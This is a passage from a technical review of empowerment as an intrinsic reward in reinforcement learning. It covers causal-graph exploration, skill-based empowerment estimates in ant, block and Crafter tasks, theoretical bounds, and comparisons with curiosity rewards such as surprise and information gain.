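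In the second stage, the program compares a restricted model, which uses only the inputs that the graph allows, with a full model that uses all of them. The intended goal is to maximise empowerment under the restricted model minus empowerment under the full model. This difference has three terms, two of them entropies. Cao and colleagues drop the entropies for simplicity and train the exploration policy on the remaining term:

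KL(p(s′ | s, a, graph) ‖ p(s′ | s, a)).

This measures how much the two models disagree, which isn't the same as control. If both models correctly predict what a gripper will do to a block, the reward is zero, however much influence the gripper has. The agent goes where the graph changes the predictions. That may be a good way to find mistakes in the graph, but it only loosely fits the term "empowerment".

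### Graphs, tasks and ablations

The clearest tests of the graph used ten objects with five possible colours. An action gives one object a new colour, and this can change the colours of other objects in turn. The objects formed a chain, a "collider" in which several objects affect the same one, or a full graph with many more connections. The table compares Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL) with CDL, using the same test for arrows:

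| Graph | Accuracy: ECL | Accuracy: CDL | True arrows found: ECL | True arrows found: CDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Collider | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 100% | 99% | 97% | 92% |

CDL had already nearly solved the first two, so only the full graph left much room for improvement. Some of ECL's gain may come from longer training. Its predictions were most accurate after 600,000 training steps, but at the 500,000 steps used for CDL, the two methods performed about equally well.

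ECL also scored 100% in a small grid where heavier objects push lighter ones, as CDL had. But Wang and colleagues point out that every variable in this grid depends on every other, so a graph with every possible arrow gets a perfect score. In the robot task, ECL's graph matched about 90% of the true one, much like CDL's. Cao and colleagues report that ECL's graph included more of the true connections among the gripper, the movable block and the action than CDL's did.

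On later tasks, such as matching colours, pushing objects and stacking blocks, the version of ECL that used CDL's test for arrows earned the highest rewards of the methods compared and generally learned faster than CDL. Cao and colleagues also tested ECL on images, using an existing method called IFactor to turn each image into a list of variables. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole while ignoring a second pole it couldn't control and a green light that it could control but that earned no reward. ECL learned faster than IFactor alone, and the agent balanced the right pole. The light is like the key display on the example screen, because the agent needs the task's reward to learn that the light doesn't matter.

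The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, make the role of empowerment less clear. A preprint of the same paper, *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), includes them in full. Learning the graph and the task together gave lower and less stable rewards than learning them in stages. Removing the curiosity reward from the third stage also lowered rewards considerably.

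Without that curiosity reward, ECL performed about as well as CDL on the colour-matching tasks, so much of its advantage there seems to come from the third stage, which follows the search for empowerment. In three tasks with simulated bodies, Cao and colleagues found that using the difference between the two models worked better than using plain empowerment under the graph, though plain empowerment also did well. They didn't test ECL with only the empowerment stage removed, which would have been the most direct way to find out what that stage adds.

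### A block that has never moved

Suppose the agent's first data contain a movable block that nothing has touched. Both models predict that the block will stay put, whatever the action. The test for arrows finds no influence, and the two models don't disagree about the block, so the exploration policy isn't directed toward it. Even if the gripper later hits the block by accident, the forward model is fixed and still predicts that the block won't move, so the loop can't discover that the block is controllable.

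Now suppose the block moved a few times in the initial data, but too rarely for the graph to include an arrow from the action. If the gripper pushes the block, the full model might give it a 90% chance of moving, while the restricted model, which can't use the action, might give it a 25% chance. The divergence is then about 1.4 bits, which rewards the agent for going back to push the block again. With more data, the program can add the missing arrow. The two models then make the same prediction, and the reward disappears.

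The loop can therefore strengthen weak evidence of control, but it needs some evidence to start. In CDL's experiments, whose environments Cao and colleagues adopted, the designers made sure this evidence was available. The actions in the colour tests change a chosen object directly. In the grid with heavy and light objects, a script made every object push every other object. For the robot, Wang and colleagues supplied ready-made skills for reaching, grasping, lifting and pushing, which the agent could aim at any object. They explain that exploring such a task from scratch is still a hard research problem, outside the scope of their paper.

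The choice of exploration reward mattered little once the robot had these skills. The graph was 90.2% accurate when the agent sought out transitions the graph predicted badly, 88.9% with an ordinary curiosity reward, and 89.1% when the agent picked skills and targets at random. Cao and colleagues used the same kind of reward to collect their first data and say they kept CDL's other settings, which probably included the skills. If so, the agent could already grasp and push the block before it began to seek empowerment.

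## Empowerment in larger worlds: a ball, blocks and a survival game

An agent that already has skills can use them to measure its empowerment. If ten skills reliably lead to ten different futures from some state, the empowerment there is at least log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues used this idea to develop Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), a method for much larger worlds than the rooms and pendulums of earlier experiments. One policy learns skills from many starting states, and a second seeks out the states from which those skills lead to clearly different futures.

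### From skills to a lower bound

As in other skill-discovery methods, the skill policy receives a random code z, and a classifier guesses the code from what happens. In SEE, each skill also has a recorded starting state s₀, so the program can estimate how much control the skills give from that particular state. The future state S₊ is the state after a random number of steps, which averages 100 in the tasks with a ball and blocks and 20 in the survival game. The estimate rests on two inequalities:

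average of log [q(z | s₀, S₊) / p(z)] ≤ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≤ E(s₀).

The left side is the average of the usual skill-discovery reward, except that the classifier also sees the starting state. The middle quantity is the effective empowerment of the current skills, and E(s₀) is the empowerment of the starting state.

An imperfect classifier lowers the estimate, as a poor decoder did in Mohamed and Rezende's method, and so does a poor set of skills. If two of four skills move the token on the example screen up, and the other two move it in two other directions, even a perfect classifier gives only 1.5 bits instead of 2, because the agent isn't using one of its options.

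The classifier compares the starting state with the later one:

f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / 0.1.

The network φ turns a state into a short list of features, and a skill's code z is a direction in that feature space. A skill gets a high score f if it changes the features in the direction of its code. To turn the score into the log ratio in the bound, the program subtracts the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over random codes. In training, the classifier learns to pick out the true code from many random ones, given the two states.

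With two-dimensional codes, a skill that moves the features one unit in the code's direction scores 2.97 bits. Moving them a tenth of a unit in that direction scores 1.10 bits, and moving them one unit at right angles to the code scores about −11.5 bits. The score therefore rewards the agent for moving far, at least as measured by φ.

### Two policies in one episode

Learning skills from every possible state would take far too long in a large world. SEE learns them only where the second policy goes. Each round of training works as follows:

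1. The seeking policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The program records the state it has reached as s₀ and draws a random code. The skill policy then follows that code for another 300 steps in the ball and block tasks, or up to 900 in the survival game.
3. The classifier trains on recent skills, and the skill policy learns to earn higher scores from it.
4. A value network predicts the total score of a skill from a given state. The program averages this prediction over eight random codes and uses the result as the seeking policy's reward.

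The switch in the middle of the episode was necessary. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the beginning of the episode, the agent still learned meaningful skills where it started, but the seeking policy no longer reliably reached the places where the agent would have had more control. This makes sense, because the agent had never tried to start a skill in those places.

They also prove that alternating between a perfect classifier and an improved skill policy never lowers the mutual information from a fixed starting state. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, so the estimates in their experiments aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds.

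### The ball and the choice of variables

The first test world was a closed arena with a ball and a simulated walking robot called an ant. The state had 42 variables, including the ant's joint angles, its position and the ball's position. Ji and colleagues gave the classifier all 42 variables in one version and only the ball's two coordinates in another. The policies received the full state in both versions, so limiting the classifier's input changed what counted as an effect without hiding anything the ant needed to move.

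In another world, a gripper could push three cubes around a bounded area, and the classifier saw the nine coordinates of the cubes. The table shows what the two policies learned:

| World | Variables that counted | Seeking policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and ball | All 42 | Went to the middle of the arena and stayed there | Walked away in different directions |
| Ant and ball | Ball's position (2) | Went to the ball | Kicked and dribbled the ball in different directions |
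| Gripper and cubes | Cubes' positions (9) | Went behind the cubes and stayed there | Knocked the cubes in different directions |

The first two rows show the central finding. When all the variables counted, the ant didn't need the ball, because it could produce plenty of different futures by walking. When only the ball counted, walking was useful only for reaching it. The learning method was the same in both versions, so the researchers' choice of variables made the ball worth controlling.

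This differs from the 2005 box experiment, in which an agent that sensed both itself and a pushable box had the most empowerment near the box. In principle, the ball should also add to the ant's empowerment, since its position is among the 42 variables. A likely explanation is that SEE measures only what its skills do. Each code in this task was a two-dimensional direction, so the ant could make its code easy to identify just by walking that way, and moving the ball as well would add little to the score. The result therefore doesn't show that the ant's true empowerment was highest in the middle of the arena.

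The two versions also had different starting positions. When only the ball counted, the ball started in the centre of the arena and the ant started most of the way there, so at first an ant heading for the ball would have looked much like one heading for the centre. The kicking skills are better evidence that the ball mattered. The cubes are cleaner evidence about the seeking policy, because they started in a corner, far from the gripper.

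Ji and colleagues gave the same variables to two older estimators, Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method and Latent-GCE. Neither moved the ant to the middle of the arena or consistently brought it to the ball. When the ant reached the ball under Latent-GCE, it kicked the ball into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it. With both methods, the agent disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for these methods themselves, though their versions reproduced the earlier results on the pendulum.

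Counting every variable also risks rewarding useless control. Belikov describes an agent that fixates on a switch because it has many settings and responds predictably. A dial with 1,024 settings would offer 10 bits of empowerment, which could easily be more than the agent gets from anything useful nearby. Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve this problem and suggests giving it a limited supply of energy, since no agent in a real environment can play with a switch forever. Ji and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by choosing which variables to count.

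### Tools and shelters in a survival game

Crafter is a two-dimensional game in the style of *Minecraft*. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water, and fights zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or building a furnace. Ji and colleagues used a faster version called Craftax-Classic, in which the agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step and chooses among 17 actions. They gave the agent no reward for achievements.

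Here the classifier's only input was the 12 numbers that describe the agent's inventory. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because seeking control over them would give the agent a reason to learn skills such as losing health on purpose.

After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier method without a task reward had unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. That method, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), rewards an agent for reaching states whose futures are hard to predict. It had done better in this game than random network distillation and two other exploration bonuses.

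This is a clear improvement, but the comparison favours SEE in two ways. To train its classifier, SEE copied states of the game and tried fresh skills from the copies, which took 0.9 extra simulator steps for every step counted towards the billion. The choice of variables probably helped too. Many achievements are for collecting a material or making a tool, so an agent that seeks control over its inventory is already pursuing much of what the score measures. Choosing variables in this way isn't unique to empowerment. In a robot-arm task, Mohamed and colleagues also tested a version of their method that counted only the future positions of a cube.

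In one recorded episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Depending on the skill it then followed, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then using it. Wood and a table give the agent many options, and each skill uses up some of them.

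Early in training, the agent also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. It learned to avoid and kill enemies, although health did not count toward its reward. A dead agent can't change its inventory, so survival mattered indirectly, as it did for the agents in the 2014 block world. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make more complex things.

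The evidence for deliberate shelter-building is weaker than the evidence for gathering and making things. The shelter evidence consists of selected episodes, though from all five training runs. Placing a table uses up wood and planting uses up a sapling, so both actions change the inventory even when no enemies are around. Some of these shelters may therefore be by-products of skills for using up materials.

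Another result complicates the link between empowerment and achievements. The term that turns the classifier's score into an estimate of information also discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out for the first 30% of training and then phases it in. The agent did best in the game when Ji and colleagues left the term out throughout, unlocking more than 9 achievements, although its reward then no longer properly estimated empowerment. It unlocked far fewer when they included the term from the start.

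### High estimates without useful behaviour

When states have many continuous variables, a classifier can learn to identify a skill's code from the starting state instead of from what the skill did. No two starting states in the ant's arena are exactly alike, and ordinary training pairs each one with a single code, so the classifier can memorize the pairs. The lower bound applies to fresh attempts. An estimate computed on memorized training data can be many bits even when the agent has no control.

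Ji and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, which they used for the ant and the gripper, trains the classifier on pairs of states taken from anywhere within a skill, which gives it many more starting points. But a state halfway through a skill already reveals something about the code, since an ant that has gone some way to the left is probably following a leftward code. The second, which they used for the survival game, copies a starting state and tries fresh skills from it. The starting state then reveals nothing about the code, but this remedy needs a simulator that can save and restore states.

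A classifier can also tell skills apart by very small movements, such as the twitch of a joint. Ji and colleagues therefore added random noise to the classifier's input, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant and 0.01 for the cubes. For a position in metres, that is 5 centimetres and 1 centimetre, so a skill has to move something further than that for the classifier to recognize it reliably.

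Even with the noise, the second remedy failed when all 42 variables counted. The skills again relied on small disturbances, and the seeking policy hardly moved. The same version worked when only the ball or the cubes counted, so choosing a few variables also made the learning problem easier.

SEE performed worse with a more flexible classifier, which could combine the two states in any way instead of comparing their features. With all 42 variables, this classifier gave a higher empowerment estimate than SEE's usual one, but the ant covered less ground. When only the ball counted, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 with the usual classifier. A higher estimate is therefore poor evidence of control unless the behaviour also improves.

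### When empowerment prepares an agent for an unknown task

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, also from October 2026, Ji and colleagues worked out when an agent at the centre of an arena is well placed for whatever comes next, as intuition suggests.

They first give "central" an exact meaning. Each skill leads to some probability distribution p over future states, and the empowerment of the starting state is

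E(s₀) = min over q of max over p of KL(p ‖ q).

The distribution q is like the centre of a circle, and empowerment is the radius, the distance from q to the farthest futures the agent can bring about. For the token in the open, q gives each of the four neighbouring squares a probability of 1/4. The divergence between any one of those squares and q is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, as before.

The same number measures how much time the agent saves by committing to a skill. If the agent starts from the same square each time and presses a random key, it needs four attempts on average to land on the square above, while an agent that always presses "up" needs one. The base-2 logarithm of this 4-to-1 ratio is again 2 bits.

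A central state in this sense does not have to be in the middle of the map. In a grid divided by a wall, with a longer look-ahead, the highest scores moved to the gap in the wall, where the agent's choice of direction most affects what it can reach soon. In another grid, a key gave access to closed areas, and the agent fetched the key before going to the middle.

To connect this with later tasks, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has learned its skills in a world with a finite number of states. Someone then gives each state a random reward, drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Averaged over all such reward assignments, the result J satisfies

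J ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8.

The information is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so J is at least about half of it. If the token's four neighbouring squares are the only states, the four skills carry 1.39 nats, and the bound guarantees a J of at least about 0.69. J is actually about 2.06, so the bound is loose, and Ji and colleagues find that it gets looser as the number of distinct outcomes grows.

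This supports the advice to keep one's options open. An agent with no control would get an average reward of zero, while one with high empowerment is guaranteed a higher average. However, the bound doesn't guarantee that a state with more empowerment has a higher expected reward. In a variant of one of the paper's examples, one starting state lets the agent reach either of two targets with certainty. Another has three targets, and the agent reaches the one it aims for 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the agent can expect 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second, because having a third target to choose from raises the expected reward more than the less reliable control lowers it.

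The guarantee fails altogether when states are continuous and nearby states have similar rewards. Suppose an agent has K skills, and each takes it in one step to its own target, where it stays. If all the targets lie within a distance ε of some point, then

I(Z; S₊ | s₀) = γ log K,

where γ is the discount factor that sets the horizon. The expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε if the reward changes by no more than 1 per unit of distance. With 1,024 skills, γ = 0.99 and targets within a millimetre of a point, the agent has 9.9 bits of effective empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, its choice of skill affects the expected reward by less than 0.002. With a continuous range of skills, the empowerment can be infinite and the choice still makes almost no difference.

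The finite case avoids this because every state gets an independent reward, so the rewards of two states a millimetre apart can differ as much as those of states in separate rooms. The noise in SEE's classifier partly addresses the problem by removing very small distinctions, but someone still has to choose the size below which distinctions are removed.

Uneven rewards can also keep empowerment from helping with later tasks, even in a finite world. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still gain nothing if the rewards vary only in ways that its skills don't affect. For example, perfect control of the key display doesn't help if every later task involves the lamp. Counting only the ball's position effectively assumes that later tasks will involve the ball, which is often reasonable but doesn't follow from empowerment.

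### Choosing what to represent

Researchers have started to look for ways an agent could make this choice itself. Levy and colleagues train the agent's representation and skills together with the empowerment objective, and aim for a representation that keeps the necessary information from the observations. This could replace a hand-written state description, but by itself it gives the agent no reason to favour a ball over its own joints.

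In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent can become too specialized if someone else defines its states, because it learns to control the peculiarities of that description. They propose representational empowerment, which instead measures the agent's control over its own knowledge. In a *Minecraft* forest, for example, an agent that seeks ordinary empowerment might build a fortress suited to the local terrain. An agent that seeks representational empowerment would learn about building techniques and materials, which would still be useful in a desert.

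Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, developed this proposal into a measure they could test. The inputs to the channel are edits to the agent's knowledge, such as adding, removing or refining a concept, and the output is the knowledge that results:

R(z) = max over p(u) of I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z).

Here z is what the agent knows now (no longer a skill code), U is a sequence of T edits, and Z_T is what the agent knows afterwards. Taken literally, this measure has a problem like the key display's. An agent that can rewrite its model in n ways scores log n even if all n versions let it do exactly the same things. Dai and colleagues therefore count only differences in which goals the agent can achieve with the model, and the n rewrites then score zero.

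They tested the idea on a game about flasks whose properties affect one another. At each step, the player changes a property of one flask and chooses to see the effects on a scale of two, four or eight levels. Finer scales distinguish more values but are noisier. The 70 players chose the middle scale 43% of the time, the finest 38% and the coarsest 19%. Representational empowerment predicted these choices best, while ordinary empowerment better predicted which property players would change.

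In simulations, agents had to work out which flask properties affected which others. They were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. All of them used ordinary empowerment to choose what to change, but they differed in how they chose the scale. On new tasks, agents that chose the scale by representational empowerment scored 0.70, compared with 0.43 for expected information gain and 0.38 for random choice. An agent that also chose the scale by ordinary empowerment scored only 0.12, because it always preferred the finest scale, which has the most distinguishable states. The comparison may be unfair to ordinary empowerment, because the version tested seems to have given too little weight to noise, which a full channel capacity would take into account.

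The agent using representational empowerment didn't always choose the most reliable scale either. When the coarsest scale was the most reliable, it still chose the finest 91% of the time. This was sensible because it had 1,000 attempts per task and could average out the noise. With only 20 attempts, it chose the coarsest scale 59% of the time.

The agent in these tests chose from a list of three scales. In a harder test, a language model proposed new concepts and actions for solving puzzles in two kinds of grid world. The agent kept a proposal if it made enough additional goals achievable to justify storing it. This rule is a practical substitute for representational empowerment and doesn't estimate channel capacity. The agent kept general actions, such as getting a key and then going on, and discarded ones tied to a particular position. In new environments of the two kinds, it succeeded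 in 47% and 48% of attempts, while an agent that kept every reliable proposal succeeded in 3% and 6%.

This is good evidence for being selective about what to keep. But the agent could judge a concept only by its practice goals. One of the new environments required placing two pairs of objects side by side. The language model had never proposed a practice goal involving a relation between two objects, so the agent couldn't discover that the concept of "next to" was useful, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time there. Dai and colleagues suggest making the practice goals more varied.

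## Whether seeking control makes an agent explore

Agents guided by empowerment have built staircases, escaped a predator and made tools. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) cites Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 experiments and describes empowerment as apparently "a viable exploration strategy empirically". Those experiments showed that agents found good positions and survived, which an agent can do by staying in one good place. They did not show that the agents saw more of the world.

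### Rewards for finding things out

Most exploration rewards pay an agent for meeting something it doesn't know yet. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared empowerment with several of them, including these three:

- Novelty is −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in state s. Choi and colleagues' bonus for taking a game character to new places was a reward of this kind.
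- Surprise, or prediction error, is −log P(s′ | s, a), where P is the probability that the agent's own model gave to what happened.
- Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the model, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new predictions and the old ones.

Learning progress, which Blaes and colleagues used to choose what to practise, is close to information gain because both reward improvement. Simple surprise often works well too. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that surprise led to efficient exploration in a wide range of environments.

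### A television that shows random pictures

A well-known weakness of rewarding surprise is that it can attract an agent to random noise. Suppose a room in a building has a television that shows one of 100 pictures at random at each step. Even a perfect model gives the right picture a probability of only 1/100, so each step in front of the television gives a reward of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If the rest of the building is predictable, it gives no reward once the agent has learned it, so the agent stays in front of the television.

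Exact empowerment ignores this television, just as it ignored the randomly blinking lamp on the example screen. The result changes if the agent gets a remote control:

| Television | Surprise under a perfect model | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by itself | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |
| One button picks a random picture, another keeps the current one | 6.64 bits on average for the random button | 0.96 bits |
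| 100 buttons, one for each picture | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |

The last television is a trap for an agent that seeks control, much like Belikov's switch with many settings.

An agent rewarded for information gain should eventually avoid the random television, because once its model has learned that all the pictures are equally likely, another picture hardly changes the model. Novelty depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the picture, the agent needs a long time to become familiar with all the combinations. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* warns that noisy regions reliably produce both novelty and surprise.

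Agents fell into this trap in simulations by Gruaz and colleagues. Some of the simulated worlds had a room where actions had random results, and agents that sought surprise spent much of their time there after learning the rest. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) proposes rewarding agents for the novelty of their surprises rather than their size. Agents rewarded this way were less inclined to watch random channels.

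### Control the agent has not found yet

An agent that seeks empowerment favors places where it can already predict the effects of its actions. It usually has to learn these effects from its own experience, so it may neglect places it hasn't explored.

Gruaz and colleagues' agents estimated the probability of each outcome by counting:

P(s′ | s, a) = [C(s, a, s′) + 1/N] / [C(s, a) + 1].

C(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, C(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to s′, and N is the number of states. Before the agent has tried an action, the formula gives every state the same probability.

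Take a world of 100 states and a state with four actions that reliably lead to four different places. Its true empowerment is 2 bits. The table shows the capacity of the agent's estimated channel, and how surprising the result of the next action would be:

| Times the agent has tried each action | Estimated empowerment | Surprise at the next result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits |
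| 10 | 1.79 bits | 0.14 bits |

An unvisited state appears to offer no control because the agent's model predicts the same thing for every action. As the agent gains experience there, its estimate of empowerment rises and its surprise falls. An agent that seeks surprise is therefore drawn to states it knows little about, while one that seeks empowerment is discouraged from visiting them.

Gruaz and colleagues tested this in worlds of 100 states, with corridors and four rooms of 16 states each. A "sink" room had 50 extra one-way routes leading into it, and a "source" room had 50 leading out. They used five types of world and ran each kind of agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each type, measuring how many states it missed, how accurate its model was and how evenly it spread its visits. Agents that sought empowerment did poorly on every measure in every type of world.

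In longer runs in worlds that contained all the kinds of room, these agents mostly stayed where they had already been, usually in the sink room. When Gruaz and colleagues gave them the true probabilities, the agents spent most of their time in the source room, which has the most options, so the measure itself wasn't drawing them to the sink. But even with perfect knowledge, they still settled in one room. Better estimates can help an agent find the room that scores highest, but they don't give it a reason to explore the others once it is there.

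Across 135 more variants of these worlds, information gain was the best reward for discovering states and learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three measures. Gruaz and colleagues did not test a mixture that included empowerment.

### Adding curiosity to control

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested such a mixture. Their grid world had walls, ice that made the agent slip, and lava that killed it. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the world.

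Their first agent kept a table of its positions and directions and learned by counting. They ran it five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps each time. With empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died. With information gain alone, it discovered the most states, but it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and often slid into the lava. With the sum of the two rewards, it explored most of the world, though no more widely than with information gain alone, and avoided the ice once it recognized it. This gave it a better ratio of discoveries to deaths than either reward alone.

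The one-step horizon probably contributed to the failure of empowerment alone. Mantiuk and colleagues measured empowerment over a single action, and the agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. These actions have three different outcomes in almost any cell without ice, even in front of a wall, where moving forward changes nothing. One-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, nearly everywhere, so even an agent with a perfect model would have little reason to move. A longer horizon would have distinguished a corner from an open area.

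The second agent used DreamerV3, a program that learns a compressed model of the world from images. Over a million steps, seeking empowerment led it to explore the starting room but not to get through the gap. Adding the two rewards together helped this agent less than it had helped the first.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained this agent in simpler worlds, some fixed and some with walls or balls that changed position at random. In the fixed worlds, the agent that sought empowerment settled in a "comfort zone" away from obstacles. In the random worlds, it kept roaming because standing still no longer preserved its control, while the agent that sought information gain got stuck near the start, watching the walls move.

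Seeking control did widen exploration here, but only because the world kept disturbing the agent. The comparison also put information gain at a disadvantage. With DreamerV3, Mantiuk and colleagues measured information gain by how far each new image corrected the model's prediction of the current state, not by how much the model learned from the image, so a wall that moves at random keeps producing corrections forever.

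The 2026 survival-game agent that sought control over its inventory also did more than earlier agents without a task reward, though it did best when its reward no longer properly estimated empowerment. Belikov's proposed energy limit would also make an agent move. The agent's controls would become unreliable when its energy ran low, so it would have to leave a favourite toy to recharge, but it could then return to the same toy.

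### Rewarding the gain in empowerment

Another approach, which Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2021) take in *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*, is to reward an agent for improving its estimate of empowerment instead of for having empowerment. In simple grid worlds, their agent still had an incentive to visit every state, but it concentrated on areas where it seemed to have more influence and avoided traps and noisy areas.

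The counting example shows why this can get an agent to leave. Suppose the reward is the rise in the estimate. Trying each of the four actions once yields 0.92 bits in total. Trying each nine more times yields another 0.87 bits in total, and after that only 0.21 bits remain, however long the agent stays. The agent gets no reward for control it already understands, so it has to look elsewhere for more.

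The random television is a harder test for this simple version. If an agent presses four keys once each and sees four different pictures, its records look the same as those of an agent whose keys choose the pictures, and its estimate also rises to 0.92 bits. Chance differences between the keys average out slowly. With 100 pictures, the estimate is still more than half a bit after 400 presses and falls to about 0.05 bits after 4,000. The agent would earn a reward for control it doesn't have. It would lose that reward later if falls in the estimate counted against it, so a reward that counted only rises would be easier to exploit.

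To make a gain, an agent also needs something to learn from. An agent that counts how often it has tried each action can treat every untried action as a possible source of control. But a neural network may predict no gain from touching a block that has never moved in its training data. The loop that Cao and colleagues built had the same problem.

Rewarding gains in empowerment removes the agent's reason to stay where empowerment is already high, but it only partly solves the problem of control the agent has not yet discovered. Gruaz and colleagues say such rewards resemble a mixture of information gain and empowerment, which suggests that much of the exploration comes from information gain.

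### Finding the reward in a task

Some studies measure how soon an agent completes a task instead of how much of the world it visits. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea that seeking control might make an agent explore, because the agent needs an accurate model to control its future.

The empowerment-inspired agent had two networks that predicted its next observation, only one of which received the action. Its reward was the error of the network without the action minus the error of the network with it, so the reward was large when the action helped predict the next observation. Both networks would predict a television showing random images equally badly, so the reward there would be about zero. The "curious" agent instead earned more for observations that a network compressed and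 reconstructed poorly, which is a form of novelty. Both agents learned with A2C, which also served as the baseline.

The three tasks were to walk through three rooms, to unlock a door with a key, and to fetch a key from behind one door to open another. The table shows the average number of steps before an agent first solved the task consistently, over ten runs:

| Task | A2C alone | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
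|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Key and door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Key behind a door | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

In the three rooms, both rewards helped a lot, and curiosity helped more. In the second task, the differences weren't statistically significant until Massari and colleagues removed one unusual run. With that run excluded, the curious agent was faster than the other two. In the third task, the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest.

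The evidence for that last advantage over the baseline is weak. Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the direction after looking at the learning curves. The reported p-value of 0.041 would be about 0.08 in a two-sided test. They also tuned each agent by hand for each task. The result for the three rooms is much stronger, but it shows that the agent found the goal sooner, not that it explored more widely.

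Garg and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty with unknown control by estimating empowerment before the agent starts exploring. Their program learns from recordings of earlier behaviour, which needn't include any rewards or labels for skills:

1. For each of 50 skills, it learns which future states the skill would lead to. It can do this from single recorded steps, because the futures of one state depend on the futures of the next.
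2. It changes the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart, while keeping their actions fairly close to the recorded ones.
3. It uses the mutual information between skills and futures as its estimate of empowerment.

The resulting maps look sensible. Empowerment is high at maze junctions and around a ball. It collapses at teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, so this learned estimate discounts noise. The estimate falls when a robot arm lifts a cube, because the gripper has to stay closed to hold it. Causal action influence, by contrast, led Seitzer and colleagues' arm to hold its object in the air.

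The recordings still limit what the program can find. In one set, the agent mostly dribbled the ball whenever it was nearby. When Garg and colleagues tied the skills ten times more tightly to the recorded actions, the program's estimate of how much choice the ball offered changed from a peak to a low point, because the recordings showed little besides dribbling there.

Garg and colleagues recognized that adding empowerment directly to the reward could keep an agent from leaving a high-empowerment state. If a junction has 3 bits of empowerment, an agent would receive 30 bits of reward for staying ten steps and 3 for walking through. Their bonus instead depends on the highest empowerment reached at any point in an attempt, so an agent that visits the junction and moves on receives as much bonus at each step as one that stays. They also reduced the bonus to zero over the first half of training.

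The agents then had to reach various goals in mazes, push a ball or move a cube. The bonus improved on the basic learner in five of the nine combinations of tasks and recordings, with five runs per combination, and made little difference in the other four. Random network distillation also did better with the bonus than without it in the cube and maze tasks. However, Garg and colleagues report the best of three bonus weights for each combination, which gives the bonus a small advantage over the basic learner.

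Neither ball task improved, although the map had a clear peak at the ball. The agent started close behind the ball, so finding it was probably not the hard part.

### Learning control before the task is known

Empowerment can also prepare an agent for a later task without widening its exploration. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents to seek empowerment in a grid world, then trained the same policies to reach particular goals. They computed the empowerment of every state from the grid world's exact rules, so the agents didn't have to discover what they could control.

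A single long horizon makes the empowerment map flat, as it did in the 2005 maze. Schneider and colleagues therefore combined many horizons:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …,

where Eₙ is the n-step empowerment and λ was 0.95. Consider a corridor of five cells where the agent can move left, move right or stay. After four steps it can reach all five cells from anywhere, so both the middle and the end have a four-step empowerment of 2.32 bits. Adding the first four horizons gives 7.88 for the middle and 6.30 for the end, because an agent in the middle has more options early on.

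The benefit of pre-training depended on the learning method. Schneider and colleagues ran 835 tests per method, to cover every goal, for REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts a policy directly, and for a basic actor-critic method. Pre-training clearly sped up learning with REINFORCE and helped the actor-critic method somewhat less. With pre-training, Deep Q-Networks learned a little faster and ended with slightly better results, while PPO showed no clear gain. Training an agent to seek states of high empowerment also worked better than training it to achieve the full capacity of each state it was in.

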